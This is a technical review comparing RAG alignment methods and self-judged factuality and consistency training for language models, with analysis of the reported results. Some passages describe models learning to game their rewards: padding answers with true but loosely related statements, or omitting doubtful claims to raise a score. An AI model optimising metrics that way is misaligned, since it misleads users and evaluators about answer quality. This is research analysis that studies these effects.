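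The two parts also reinforce each other. On Natural Questions, their separate gains add up to 3.29 points, but using both adds 4.12. On TriviaQA, using both adds 1.19 points more than the sum of the separate gains. The pre-aligned stage adds 0.89 points on Natural Questions without the trained reranker and 1.72 with it. This may be because learning to recognise helpful documents is more useful when the reranker supplies more of them.

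The scores are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, but the paper does not report how much the runs varied. On Natural Questions, which has 3,610 test questions, 0.83 points is about 30 questions, and the standard error of a single accuracy score at this level is also about 0.8 points. Comparing variants on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, and the same pattern appears on TriviaQA (about 11,300 test questions) and in the F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. The reranker's larger contribution is fairly secure, while the reinforcement is likely but less certain.

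It is less clear how much of the reranker's gain comes from learning this reader's preferences. Dong and colleagues do not specify whether an ordinary reranker replaces the trained one when they remove it. If none does, the 2.40-point gain includes the benefit of reranking in general. Adding BGE without preference training raised the plain system's score on Natural Questions from 50.94 to 52.43 but lowered its score on TriviaQA from 63.90 to 62.70. Reranking in general is therefore a poor explanation for the gain on TriviaQA.

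Even the version with neither part, which still trains on the questions that GPT-3.5 rewrote, beats plain retrieval by 0.97 points on Natural Questions and 1.60 on TriviaQA. Removing those questions from the full system lowers scores by 2.13 points on Natural Questions and 2.62 on TriviaQA, more than removing the pre-aligned stage, which the paper calls self-alignment (1.72 and 2.21).

The ablation covers only Llama-2-7B, the reader that gained most from the full system on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The newer Llama-3-8B gained 2.62 and 2.50 points respectively, about half as much or less. The published results don't show whether the reranker would account for the same share of those smaller gains.

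The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as readers. They could not change these models' weights, so they gave them only the documents chosen by the trained reranker, and the results don't measure the effect of internal alignment. Even capable readers can evidently benefit from a better choice of documents. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's score rose from 47.47 to 51.60 and GPT-4's from 54.04 to 56.45. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, GPT-4 gained 5.33 points, more than Llama-2-7B gained from both kinds of alignment.

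### Whether the bias was removed

The paper's conclusion describes the pre-aligned stage as a way to "remove knowledge biases". To support this, the paper compares answers from memory with answers based on the top three documents. With DPA-RAG, the share of unaligned cases fell and the share of aligned cases rose. The share of "both correct" cases rose even more, so the system probably didn't reduce unaligned cases merely by making the reader forget what it knew.

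But this comparison tests the whole system. The reranker now selects different documents, so the number of unaligned cases would fall even if the reader were as easy to mislead as before. Dong and colleagues say that the reranker first eliminates misaligned documents and the reader then makes better use of the rest. To isolate the reader's bias, they would have had to give the same misleading documents to readers trained with and without the pre-aligned stage. They report no such test in the main text or the appendix, nor any test of whether the effect persists after rewording or later training. Their evidence shows that the system was misled less often, but not that a bias was removed from the reader.

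The paper's case studies also show how much the scores depend on the dataset's answers. One question asks where *Diary of a Wimpy Kid* was filmed, and a retrieved passage about the second film names both Vancouver and New Westminster. The baseline's answer, "New Westminster, British Columbia", counts as wrong, and DPA-RAG's answer, "Vancouver", counts as right. The baseline gave a location that its documents support, but the researchers conclude that unaligned knowledge misled it. A model trained on labels like this one can learn to match the answer key without becoming any harder to mislead.

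### Changing only the documents

External alignment was used on its own before DPA-RAG. REPLUG (2023) treats the language model as a black box and uses its output probabilities to train the retriever to rank documents higher when they help the model predict the right text. With GPT-3.5 as the reader, Dong and colleagues report Natural Questions scores of 47.47 for plain retrieval, 49.67 for REPLUG and 51.60 for DPA-RAG. DPA-RAG supplied GPT-3.5 only with reranked documents, so its comparison with REPLUG is between two external methods.

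DPA-RAG's labels record whether a passage changed an answer from wrong to right or the reverse, so they cannot distinguish a slightly helpful passage from a very helpful one. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GainRAG*, describe such measures of preference as coarse and replace them with a continuous one. They start from the perplexity of the correct answer, a number that is low when the model finds the answer easy to predict. A low value could mean either that the passage helped or that the model already knew the answer. They therefore adjust each token's probability by how much the passage $c$ changed it:

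$$
\tilde p(a \mid q, c) \;\propto\; p(a \mid q, c)\left(\frac{p(a \mid q, c)}{p(a \mid q)}\right)^{0.5}
$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a$ is a token of the answer. The numerator is the token's probability with the passage, and the denominator is its probability from memory. A lower perplexity of the correct answer under $\tilde p$ means a greater gain from the passage.

Suppose there are only two possible birth dates, each a single token. For one person, the model gives the true date a probability of 0.2 from memory and 0.6 after reading a passage. For another, the probability is 0.6 in both cases. The ordinary perplexity with the passage is 1.67 for both people. The adjustment lowers it to 1.27 for the first person, because the passage made the true date more likely, and leaves it at 1.67 for the second, because the passage didn't change the probability.

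The adjustment does less when the passages concern the same question. In this two-date example, it cannot change their order, because the probability from memory is the same for every passage. It only widens the gaps between them. With longer answers and more alternatives, it can also change the order. Training without the adjustment lowered exact match by 1.4 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset of questions that require several facts. Each test used 500 questions, so the differences amount to seven and ten answers. (Exact match here means that the response contains the correct answer.)

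Jiang and colleagues train a selector, also initialised from BGE, to predict these gains. The reader, Llama-3-8B, stays unchanged and also writes a short background passage from memory. The selector compares this passage with the 100 retrieved ones and passes on only the one with the highest predicted gain. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, this external component chose the model's memory over every retrieved document for about half of the questions.

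On WebQuestions, a set of questions drawn from Google's search suggestions, Llama-3-8B scored 44.39 in exact match without documents and 35.04 with ordinary retrieval. GainRAG raised the score to 42.51, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. On F1, GainRAG scored 39.17, compared with 35.90 for the model without documents. Longer responses tend to score higher on exact match because they have more chances to include the correct answer, so neither measure alone is enough to tell whether retrieval helped.

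GainRAG scored 41.97 on Natural Questions, compared with 38.14 for ordinary retrieval and 31.25 without documents. Its score fell to 32.41 without selector training, but only to 41.25 without the background passage. The background passage mattered more on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In some cases, the selector chose passages containing the correct answer less often than before, yet the reader's answers improved, which supports Dong and colleagues' view that relevance and usefulness differ. Jiang and colleagues did not test GainRAG against DPA-RAG. Their scores are not comparable with those of Dong and colleagues, who used different readers and fine-tuned the ones whose weights they could change.

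Later work on the external side takes a similar approach. In *Uplift-RAG*, Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025) also value a document by its benefit beyond what the model already knows, and they vary the number of documents to suit the question. *Rank4Gen* (2026) uses DPO to train a ranker that is given a description of the reader, so it can order the same documents differently for different models. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) trains a reranker to prefer documents that enable a frozen generator to produce the dataset's answer, and periodically collects new preference pairs as the reranker changes.

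### Later systems that train both sides

Two other systems do internal and external alignment in the reverse order from DPA-RAG. *RAG-DDR* (Li, Mei and colleagues, 2024) first trains a reader with DPO. It samples the reader's answers with and without documents, scores the answers automatically, and pairs the best with the worst. It then trains a second model to keep or discard each document according to its effect on the final answer.

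Song, Long and Chang (2026) introduce CoRAG in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*. CoRAG trains a reranker and a reader together on one reward, which is 1 if the response contains the gold answer and 0 otherwise. The reader is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they get a higher reward than others in the same batch. The reranker learns to favour documents that were in the prompt when the reader succeeded. All the training questions come from PopQA, so results on other datasets test whether the training carries over.

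Results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA for the three systems are as follows.

| System and reader | Dataset | Neither | External only | Internal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-RAG, Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 51.91 | 54.31 | 52.80 | 56.03 |
| | TriviaQA | 65.50 | 67.95 | 66.52 | 70.16 |
| RAG-DDR, Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 46.2 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| | TriviaQA | 84.0 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
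| CoRAG, Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 63.21 | 62.46 | 69.77 | 72.49 |
| | TriviaQA | 74.97 | 75.00 | 80.76 | 81.00 |

The rows are comparable only within a system because the document collections and scoring methods differ. In RAG-DDR, training the reader raised the Natural Questions score by 4.0 points, and training the document filter raised it by 0.6. Training both raised it by 4.5, slightly less than the sum. In CoRAG, the trained reader with an ordinary reranker gained 6.56 points, while the trained reranker with an ordinary reader lost 0.75. Using both trained components gained 9.28 points.

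Much of the reversal probably arises because the internal gains measure different things. Every version of DPA-RAG with an open reader, including the one with neither part, fine-tunes that reader on question answering, so the internal gain covers only the pre-aligned stage. RAG-DDR and CoRAG start from a reader with no such training, so their internal gain covers everything the reader learns, including how to phrase an answer so that it scores as correct. The external parts also differ, because DPA-RAG's reranker can promote a useful passage from far down a list of 100, while RAG-DDR's filter can only keep or discard the passages it receives. These results do not show that either kind of alignment is generally more effective.

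CoRAG's figures also come from a different kind of ablation, in which Song and colleagues trained both parts together and then replaced one with its untrained counterpart for the test. When they trained only the reader, it scored 63.37 on Natural Questions, barely above the untrained system. The jointly trained reader scored 69.77 with the same ordinary reranker. Most of the benefit seems to come from how the reader was trained, perhaps because it saw a changing selection of documents. The jointly trained reader also became less sensitive to document order. Shuffling the documents lowered its score by 0.36 points, compared with 2.96 for the reader from an earlier system. Song and colleagues note that a better reranker helps less when the reader depends less on the ranking.

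Li, Mei and colleagues also measured the reader's bias more directly than Dong and colleagues did. They selected questions that the original model answered correctly from memory and counted how often it still answered correctly when given documents. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, accuracy on this set was 80.0% before training, so documents misled the model on a fifth of the questions it knew. Accuracy rose to 88.4% after one round of training and to 89.3% after a second.

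When the retrieved documents contained the correct answer, the reader's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.6% over the same two rounds. It therefore did not become harder to mislead simply by ignoring documents, which would only have replaced one bias with another. Documents still misled the trained reader on 10.7% of the questions that the original model had known.

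## Self-Alignment for Factuality: training on the model's own truth judgements

Zhang and colleagues used a model's own verdicts on its claims to reduce false statements without an answer key for every prompt, whereas CoRAG rewarded its reader for responses that contained a dataset's answer. They used DPO to train Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B to prefer responses whose claims the model judged to be true. The share of supported claims in Llama-2-7B's biographies rose from 40.54% to 46.50%, but the biographies also grew longer and contained more false claims. That result came from the stronger of two versions, which needed gold answers to about 82,000 prompts to improve the judge.

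### From sampled biographies to preference pairs

For each person, the model writes 30 biographies. Once GPT-3.5 has turned these into claims and questions, the model being trained scores each claim by p(True), its prompted confidence that the claim is correct. The score of a whole biography $y$ with $n$ claims is the average:

$$
s(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{True} \mid q_i, c_i)
$$

Here $c_i$ is a claim and $q_i$ is its question. The researchers rank the biographies by $s$, mark a fixed share at the top as preferred, and pair each of these with each of the rest, leaving out pairs with equal scores. With ten biographies and the top 20% preferred, this gives up to 16 pairs. The experiments used the top 50% for Llama-2-7B, which gives up to 225 pairs per person, and the top 30% for the weaker Llama-7B, which gives up to 189. They then train the original model on these pairs with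 DPO. The training prompts for biographies covered only 50 people, and the test covered another 100.

Because the score is an average, leaving out a doubtful claim raises it. If nine claims each score 0.9 and the birth date scores 0.4, the biography averages 0.85 with the date and 0.90 without it, so DPO can teach the model to omit doubtful claims as easily as to correct them. Averaging also makes calibration matter, even though all the biographies answer the same prompt. If the judge gives 0.9 to almost any claim about an award and 0.6 to almost any claim about a date, biographies that list awards will score higher regardless of their accuracy.

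In one of the paper's examples, the improvement looks like omission. When asked for a biography of the rapper Waka Flocka Flame, the original Llama-2-7B gives a birth date, a birthplace and an album's chart position. Zhang and colleagues count fewer errors in the trained model's biography, but it leaves out all three details, including the birth date that a reader might want.

### FactTune and agreement among samples

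Self-Alignment for Factuality takes its method of sampling responses, scoring their claims and training with DPO from FactTune, introduced a few months earlier in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). FactTune also uses GPT-3.5 to turn claims into questions. It then samples 20 new answers to each question, groups the answers that match, and uses the largest group's share as the claim's score, rather than asking the model whether the claim is true.

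This score measures how consistently the model answers the question, regardless of what the biography claimed. If a biography gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1951 and 17 of the 20 new answers give 1955, the claim scores 0.85 even though those answers contradict it. p(True) could catch this error because it judges the claim itself. This is a better argument for p(True) than the general objection that sampling depends on the model's ability to generate.

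FactTune's labels also do not always come from the model being trained. Tian and colleagues took both the training responses and the 20 new answers from Llama-7B, even when they were training Llama-2-7B, so the labels for the newer model came from the older one.

A second version of FactTune scores the same responses by checking each claim against Wikipedia, which allows a clean comparison between a model's own confidence and outside evidence. The table below gives the results for Llama-7B, where the confidence scores are the model's own. The first row is the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled responses, and all figures are claims per response.

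| Labels | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical questions: correct | Medical questions: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.78 | 12.16 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Agreement among samples | 10.59 | 2.94 | 12.31 | 6.88 |
| Wikipedia | 14.81 | 3.75 | 10.88 | 4.50 |

Training on agreement removed about three-quarters of the false claims in biographies, along with almost a quarter of the correct ones. On medical questions, it increased both false and correct claims. Training on the Wikipedia labels reduced false claims on both tasks without reducing correct ones. Human raters who checked responses against the relevant Wikipedia articles confirmed the gain from these labels, rating the biographies 58.2% accurate before training and 84.6% after. Tian and colleagues did not report a human check of the agreement version.

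Both versions changed the style of the responses. Sentences became simpler and more direct, and some biographies presented facts out of chronological order.

### Teaching the judge with gold answers

Zhang and colleagues found that the untuned judge was overconfident. To improve it, they devised self-knowledge tuning, which trains the model to give better verdicts before it labels any preference pairs. They took 49,862 prompts based on Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks meant to be hard for language models. The model answered each prompt 30 times. A separate language model, DeBERTa, compared every answer with the gold answer and marked it correct if each implied the other. This produced about 2.47 million examples, each with a right verdict $r_+$ and a wrong verdict $r_-$ on answer $a$ to question $q$. The loss for one example is

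$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(r_+ \mid q, a) - \log \pi(r_- \mid q, a)\big)
$$

This resembles the DPO loss without a reference model. Since $\sigma(\log u - \log v)$ equals $u/(u+v)$, it reduces to

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\pi(r_+ \mid q, a)}{\pi(r_+ \mid q, a) + \pi(r_- \mid q, a)}
$$

so the model is simply learning to classify answers as true or false. If it gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.3 for a wrong answer, the right verdict has a third of the total and the loss is 1.10. The researchers kept duplicate answers in the data. An answer that the model gives 20 times out of 30 therefore counts 20 times, which they found helps calibration.

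The paper tests the judge by how often it scores a correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, a measure called AUROC on which guessing yields 50%. On CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, self-knowledge tuning raised Llama-2-7B's AUROC from 79.76% to 84.65%. The paper tests truthfulness on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. There the untuned judge was close to guessing, at 51.33%, and the tuned one was only moderately better, at 59.02%.

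Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluating facts is easier than generating them. The tuned judge chose the right option more often than the original model on all five multiple-choice datasets. But the untuned judge did slightly worse than the original model on two of them, MedQA's medical licensing questions (29.69% against 30.71%) and MMLU's questions on a wide range of academic subjects (43.29% against 44.76%). The tuned judge's advantage also includes whatever it learned from the gold answers.

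### What improved and what got worse

Zhang and colleagues report these results for Llama-2-7B:

| Measure | Original model | Trained with untuned judge | Trained with tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 28.90 | 43.15 | 44.10 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers (%) | 50.41 | 44.52 | 55.07 |
| TruthfulQA, informative answers (%) | 88.22 | 94.93 | 98.08 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative (%) | 39.04 | 41.10 | 53.42 |
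| Biographies, FActScore (%) | 40.54 | 42.73 | 46.50 |
| Correct claims per biography | 8.84 | 8.46 | 12.12 |
| False claims per biography | 12.65 | 11.17 | 14.44 |

FActScore is the share of a biography's claims that a reference source supports, averaged over biographies.

The gain in multiple-choice accuracy is hard to interpret because the scoring method changed along with the model. The original model's answer was the option it was most likely to generate, while a trained model's answer was the option with the highest p(True). The preference pairs for this task also contained verdicts instead of answers, so training improved the model's ability to judge answers, and the result gives little evidence about what it generates. Llama-2-7B without this training, when scored by p(True), chose the right option 32.64% of the time on a slightly larger set of TruthfulQA questions. Against that baseline,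 the gain from training on the untuned judge's labels is closer to 10 points than 14. The tuned judge scored 43.97% by itself on the larger set, so the model trained on its labels hardly improved on it.

In the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a model can raise its truthful share by declining to answer. After training with the untuned judge, Llama-2-7B declined to answer less often, and a larger share of its answers were false. The combined score still rose by two points, which hides the drop in truthfulness. One would expect this drop from a judge that can barely tell true from false on these questions.

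Labels based on agreement had a similar effect. In the two variants Zhang and colleagues tried, the truthful share fell to 44.38% and 44.66%, while the combined score rose to 42.33% and 43.84%, both above the untuned judge's 41.10%. So for Llama-2-7B, asking for a verdict beat counting samples only after the gold answers had improved the verdicts. For Llama-7B, the untuned judge already beat both variants.

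The trade-off was different for biographies, where Llama-2-7B with the tuned judge made 37% more correct claims and 14% more false ones. The share of claims that were correct therefore rose, even though the number of errors also grew. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as significantly reducing factual errors, but they are comparing it with FactTune, which produced 16.16 false claims per biography in their own run, while the original model produced 12.65. The longer biographies contain more true facts about the person, but anyone who copies every claim will also copy more false ones, so whether they are better depends on the use.

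With the untuned judge, false claims fell to 11.17 and correct ones dipped slightly, so the weaker judge produced the more cautious writer.

The method can also reduce errors. With the tuned judge, Llama-7B's false claims fell from 16.92 to 13.49 per biography, and its correct ones rose from 7.70 to 8.54. The researchers chose a different preferred share for each model, so it is unclear whether the model or the share explains the difference in results between models. Ordinary fine-tuning on biographies written by GPT-4 raised Llama-7B's FActScore from 30.72% to only 32.17%, while self-alignment raised it to 38.28%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitating a more knowledgeable model trains a smaller one to state facts it has not learned.

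Zhang and colleagues' version of FactTune increased false claims in both models, whereas Tian and colleagues had found a steep fall in false claims in biographies. Zhang and colleagues point to their much smaller set of training prompts, which covered 50 people against 296. The choice of people may also matter, because a model with less knowledge of its subjects produces less correct material for any judge to select. The original FactTune study used well-known individuals, and its Llama-2-7B already got about 70% of claims right before preference training.

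Some errors remained after training, probably because the judge makes them too. Zhang and colleagues read 100 false answers that Llama-2-7B still gave to TruthfulQA questions after training with the tuned judge. Some repeated superstitions, such as that crossing paths with a black cat brings bad luck. Others accepted a false premise, such as that a discredited paper had confirmed a link between a vaccine and autism. The researchers recommend human-annotated data for these cases.

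### Self-judgement without GPT-3.5

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, object that neither earlier method is truly self-supervised, because both need GPT-3.5 to extract claims and write questions. Their method, ACPO, again relies on agreement between the model's responses, but without generating questions. The model writes 30 responses, and ACPO treats each sentence as one fact. It uses a small embedding model to turn the sentences into vectors, then groups similar ones. A sentence in a group of two or more adds one point to its response, and a sentence alone in its group subtracts one. The responses with the highest and lowest totals form the preference pair for DPO.

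This is lenient in one respect, since a falsehood that appears in two of the 30 responses earns a point. It also uses a total, whereas the earlier methods use an average, so it can favour longer responses. For example, a response with 20 repeated sentences and five unique ones scores 15, while one with ten repeated sentences and no unique ones scores 10.

The results for two models of 2024 depended on how consistent each model was to begin with:

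| Model and test | Supported claims (%) | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8 → 82.1 | 121.2 → 143.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9 → 58.0 | 61.0 → 68.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0 → 84.6 | 90.2 → 70.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7 → 51.8 | 88.4 → 67.1 |

Multiplying the number of claims by the unsupported share gives a rough count of errors. For Llama-3-8B, this count rises from about 24 to 26 on LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers of several paragraphs, and from 27 to 29 on biographies. Llama-2-7B, an older model, showed the same pattern with a different kind of self-generated label. For Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, errors fall from about 52 to 32 per biography, while correct claims fall from about 37 to 35. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues explain that Phi-3-mini's samples agree with one another less often, so shorter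 responses, which avoid penalties, tend to score higher.

In three of the four tests, ACPO had a higher supported share than FactAlign, which takes its labels from Wikipedia. Its average lead was 1.95 points. This is the best evidence here that a model's agreement with itself can work about as well as retrieved evidence as a label. But the two methods also have different training objectives, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels as cleanly as FactTune's comparison did.

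*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries more directly to keep answers detailed. Its reward covers both recall, measured against a checklist of facts, and precision, estimated by a separate model trained to recognise true claims. The checklist is based on verified facts that the base model already expresses, so the reward discourages the model from omitting what it knows without demanding facts it lacks. Computing the checklist in advance avoids searches during training, but verifying the facts still relies on outside help.

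### Rewards checked against retrieved evidence

Much of the work since 2025 lets retrieved pages settle whether a claim is true. It also tends to replace DPO's fixed set of pairs with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new responses and the reward applies to those. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before writing a long answer. Another model extracts the claims from each answer and checks them against Google results. The reward is

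$$
R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,B
$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that the search supports. $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the new answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise, while $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. The judge is the base model itself, so the model's own judgement still has a role, but it decides quality and relevance instead of truth. The 1 in the first denominator discourages very short answers: a single correct claim earns 0.5, ten earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98.

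With no weight on detail and a small weight on relevance, the share of claims that were supported rose from 45.0% to 68.1% across six benchmarks. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time. DPO on pairs labelled by the same search reached nearly the same supported share, 67.8%, but answer quality fell, with GPT-4o preferring its answers only 37.8% of the time.

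Counts of supported claims can be misleading. When the reward included only truth and detail, without the relevance term, 74.5% of claims were supported, with 38.3 supported claims per answer, the best combination in the study. Yet GPT-4o preferred these answers only 36.9% of the time, because the model had filled them with true but loosely related statements. In an early run, the model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes by naming his profession and then listing facts about immigration law. FActScore would not penalise such an answer. Zhang and colleagues did ask GPT-4 to compare biographies for relevance and helpfulness. Their tuned version did well, but they compared it with other trained versions and not with the original model.

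*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. A response earns 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. This favours leaving out doubtful claims. If a response makes ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, its chance of being free of errors is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Adding an eleventh claim that is only 50% likely to be right halves that chance to 17%, but lowers the expected share of correct claims only from 90% to 86%.

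Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, learned to leave such claims out. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so false claims fell from about 21 to 5. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests, barely changed, from 54.7 to 53.9. Training with a reward equal to the share of supported claims lowered that score to 42.2. Under the strict rule, very short answers can earn a high reward because they rarely contradict anything, and the model learned to give them when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak.

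The same training made the model much less willing to answer short factual questions. On PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, the original model answered roughly 20% of questions correctly and 71% incorrectly, and declined the rest. After training, it answered 18% correctly and 27% incorrectly, and declined 55%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. The model had learned to withhold guesses, most of which would have been wrong, without gaining or losing facts.

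Factuality training can cause larger losses in other abilities. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.2-3B and found that existing factuality training, including a reinforcement learning method called TruthRL, reduced false statements but brought weaker or inconsistent gains in task quality. Ordinary fine-tuning improved quality but increased false statements. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) introduces F-DPO, which keeps DPO but corrects its preference data. F-DPO labels each response true or false, swaps the preference order in any pair where the preferred response is less factual, and requires a wider margin where the two responses differ in factuality.

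A later study found much smaller benefits from the two retrieval-based rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, ran both on several models and measured F1, which here combines the share of supported claims with their number relative to an expected total. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.60 | 65.63 | 61.51 |
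| Abstention | 37.87 | 30.24 | 24.17 |
| Share of supported claims as reward | 59.93 | 65.16 | 67.95 |
| No-contradiction reward | 59.73 | 65.76 | 68.10 |
| Calibrated claims | 63.23 | 69.11 | 71.79 |

The no-contradiction reward improved Llama-3.1-8B by 6.59 points but barely improved Qwen3-8B, the model on which the original study had reported a large fall in false claims. If correct claims had again held steady while false ones fell by three-quarters, F1 should have risen clearly. The disagreement is unresolved, since the two studies use different checkers and the rerun may not match the original training in every detail. Training models to abstain had a clearer effect. F1 fell by more than 20 points on every model, because a model that declines a whole question when it is unsure also withholds everything it does know about the subject.

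The last row is Luo and colleagues' own method, which applies the judgement to parts of an answer. They check each step of a model's reasoning against search results and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to keep what the reliable steps support and to remove or soften the rest. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the average supported share from 67.79% to 79.80%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer together. Search and GPT-5 provide the supervision during training, but when the model later answers a question, it labels its own reasoning and uses the labels to decide what to include.

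## Training a model's answers and its checks of them to agree

The factuality methods train the generator to follow a verdict from the model itself or from a search. Consistency training aims for agreement between the generator and the validator, and can change either one, depending on the method. In three papers from 2023 to 2026, this training raised agreement substantially, in one case from 65% to 94%, but only sometimes improved accuracy. In the latest paper, a good part of the disagreement also disappeared without any training once the generator's score was adjusted for how common an answer is.

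### Keeping the cases where both roles agree

The simplest way to test agreement is to have a model answer a question, ask it whether the answer is right, and count how often it says yes. But a model that always says yes would score 100%. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by randomizing the expected response. In arithmetic, the generator prompt asks at random for a correct or an incorrect answer, and the validator should say "True" or "False" to match. In trivia, the generator writes one correct and one misleading answer, and the validator has to pick the correct one when they are shown in random order. A validator that ignores the answers scores about 50% on either test.

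The other four tasks were changing one number in an equation to reach a new total, rewriting text in a given style, replying harmlessly to harmful questions, and keeping to a persona when the task conflicts with it. In June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 79.1%, and the open model Alpaca-30B in 59.9%. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 because of the persona task, where it often declined to write the text and named its persona in the refusal, which made the persona easy for the validator to identify. Without that task, GPT-4 scored higher.

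To improve consistency, Li and colleagues collect a model's answers and its verdicts on them, discard the cases where the two disagree, and fine-tune the model on the rest. The trained model then produces a larger set of cases where they agree, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on that set. The method uses no gold labels, although another model, text-davinci-003, wrote many of the inputs, including the harmful questions and the personas.

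Keeping only the answers that a model's generator and validator agree on can improve the training data if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the generator answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the validator judges 80 of the 100 answers correctly. If the validator is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it accepts 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted answers are right. But if the two share misconceptions, all 20 of the validator's mistakes may be wrong answers that it accepts. Then it accepts 70 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so only 78% are right, and training on them reinforces the shared errors.

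In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Li and colleagues reported how accurate the filtered data was. In arithmetic, filtering raised the accuracy of Alpaca-30B's answers from 66% to 83% and of its verdicts from 72% to 91%. In trivia, it raised the answers' F1 score only from 0.39 to 0.41. One possible reason is that the generator and validator share most of their factual errors. Another is that the generator's two trivia answers can both be wrong, which leaves the validator no correct option.

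The following percentages are averages of the published results for Alpaca-30B over the six tasks. The starting consistency is higher than 59.9% because this time the model reasoned step by step in the two mathematical tasks.

| Round of training | Consistency | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| First | 85.9 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| Second | 93.0 | 77.5 | 88.3 |
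| Third | 94.1 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Training on all the cases without the filter left consistency at 63.4%, so the gain came from the filter. Most of the improvement in accuracy came in the first round. In the third round, consistency rose by another point, but the generator's average score fell by more than three points. The generator's accuracy fell most on the equation task, from 62.5% to 47.5%, while consistency stayed at 97%.

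Consistency and accuracy diverged most clearly on trivia, the task closest to recalling a birth date. Over three rounds, consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the generator's accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5% and the validator's from 65.4% to 69.6%. Training without the filter gave the generator slightly higher accuracy, 68.4%. The smaller Alpaca-7B became more consistent on trivia while its generator score fell from 62.6 to 50.4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because the generator and validator can make the same mistake.

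Whether a model looks consistent also depends on how the validator prompt puts the question. When Li and colleagues asked Alpaca-30B for a true-or-false verdict on each trivia answer, instead of a choice between two, its consistency before training was 51.3%, about the level of chance. Training raised it only to 54.5%. They describe the trends in the two formats as similar, but the gain was about 3 points with true-or-false verdicts and 16 with a choice between two answers.

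### Agreement over every candidate answer

In RankAlign, Rodriguez and colleagues measure agreement as the Pearson correlation between the generator's and validator's log-odds across all questions and candidate answers. They report it as a percentage, which is 100 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

The correlation can be high just because both roles score true answers higher than false ones, even if the roles disagree about the order within each group. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also calculate the correlation separately for true and false answers. For Gemma-2-2B on category membership (whether a bee is an insect, for example), it was 76.4 overall but 54.8 among true answers and 45.1 among false ones.

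RankAlign trains on pairs of questions with candidate answers. In its main version, the generator sets the order and the validator learns to match it. If the generator's log-probability for one answer exceeds that for the other by at least 2.5, which means that the answer is about 12 times as likely, the first becomes the winner. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{yes} \mid v_w) - \log p(\text{yes} \mid v_l)]\big)
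$$

where $v_w$ and $v_l$ are the validator prompts that propose the winning and the losing answer. DPO compares two responses to one prompt, whereas this loss compares the same response, "yes", after two different prompts. It also has no reference model.

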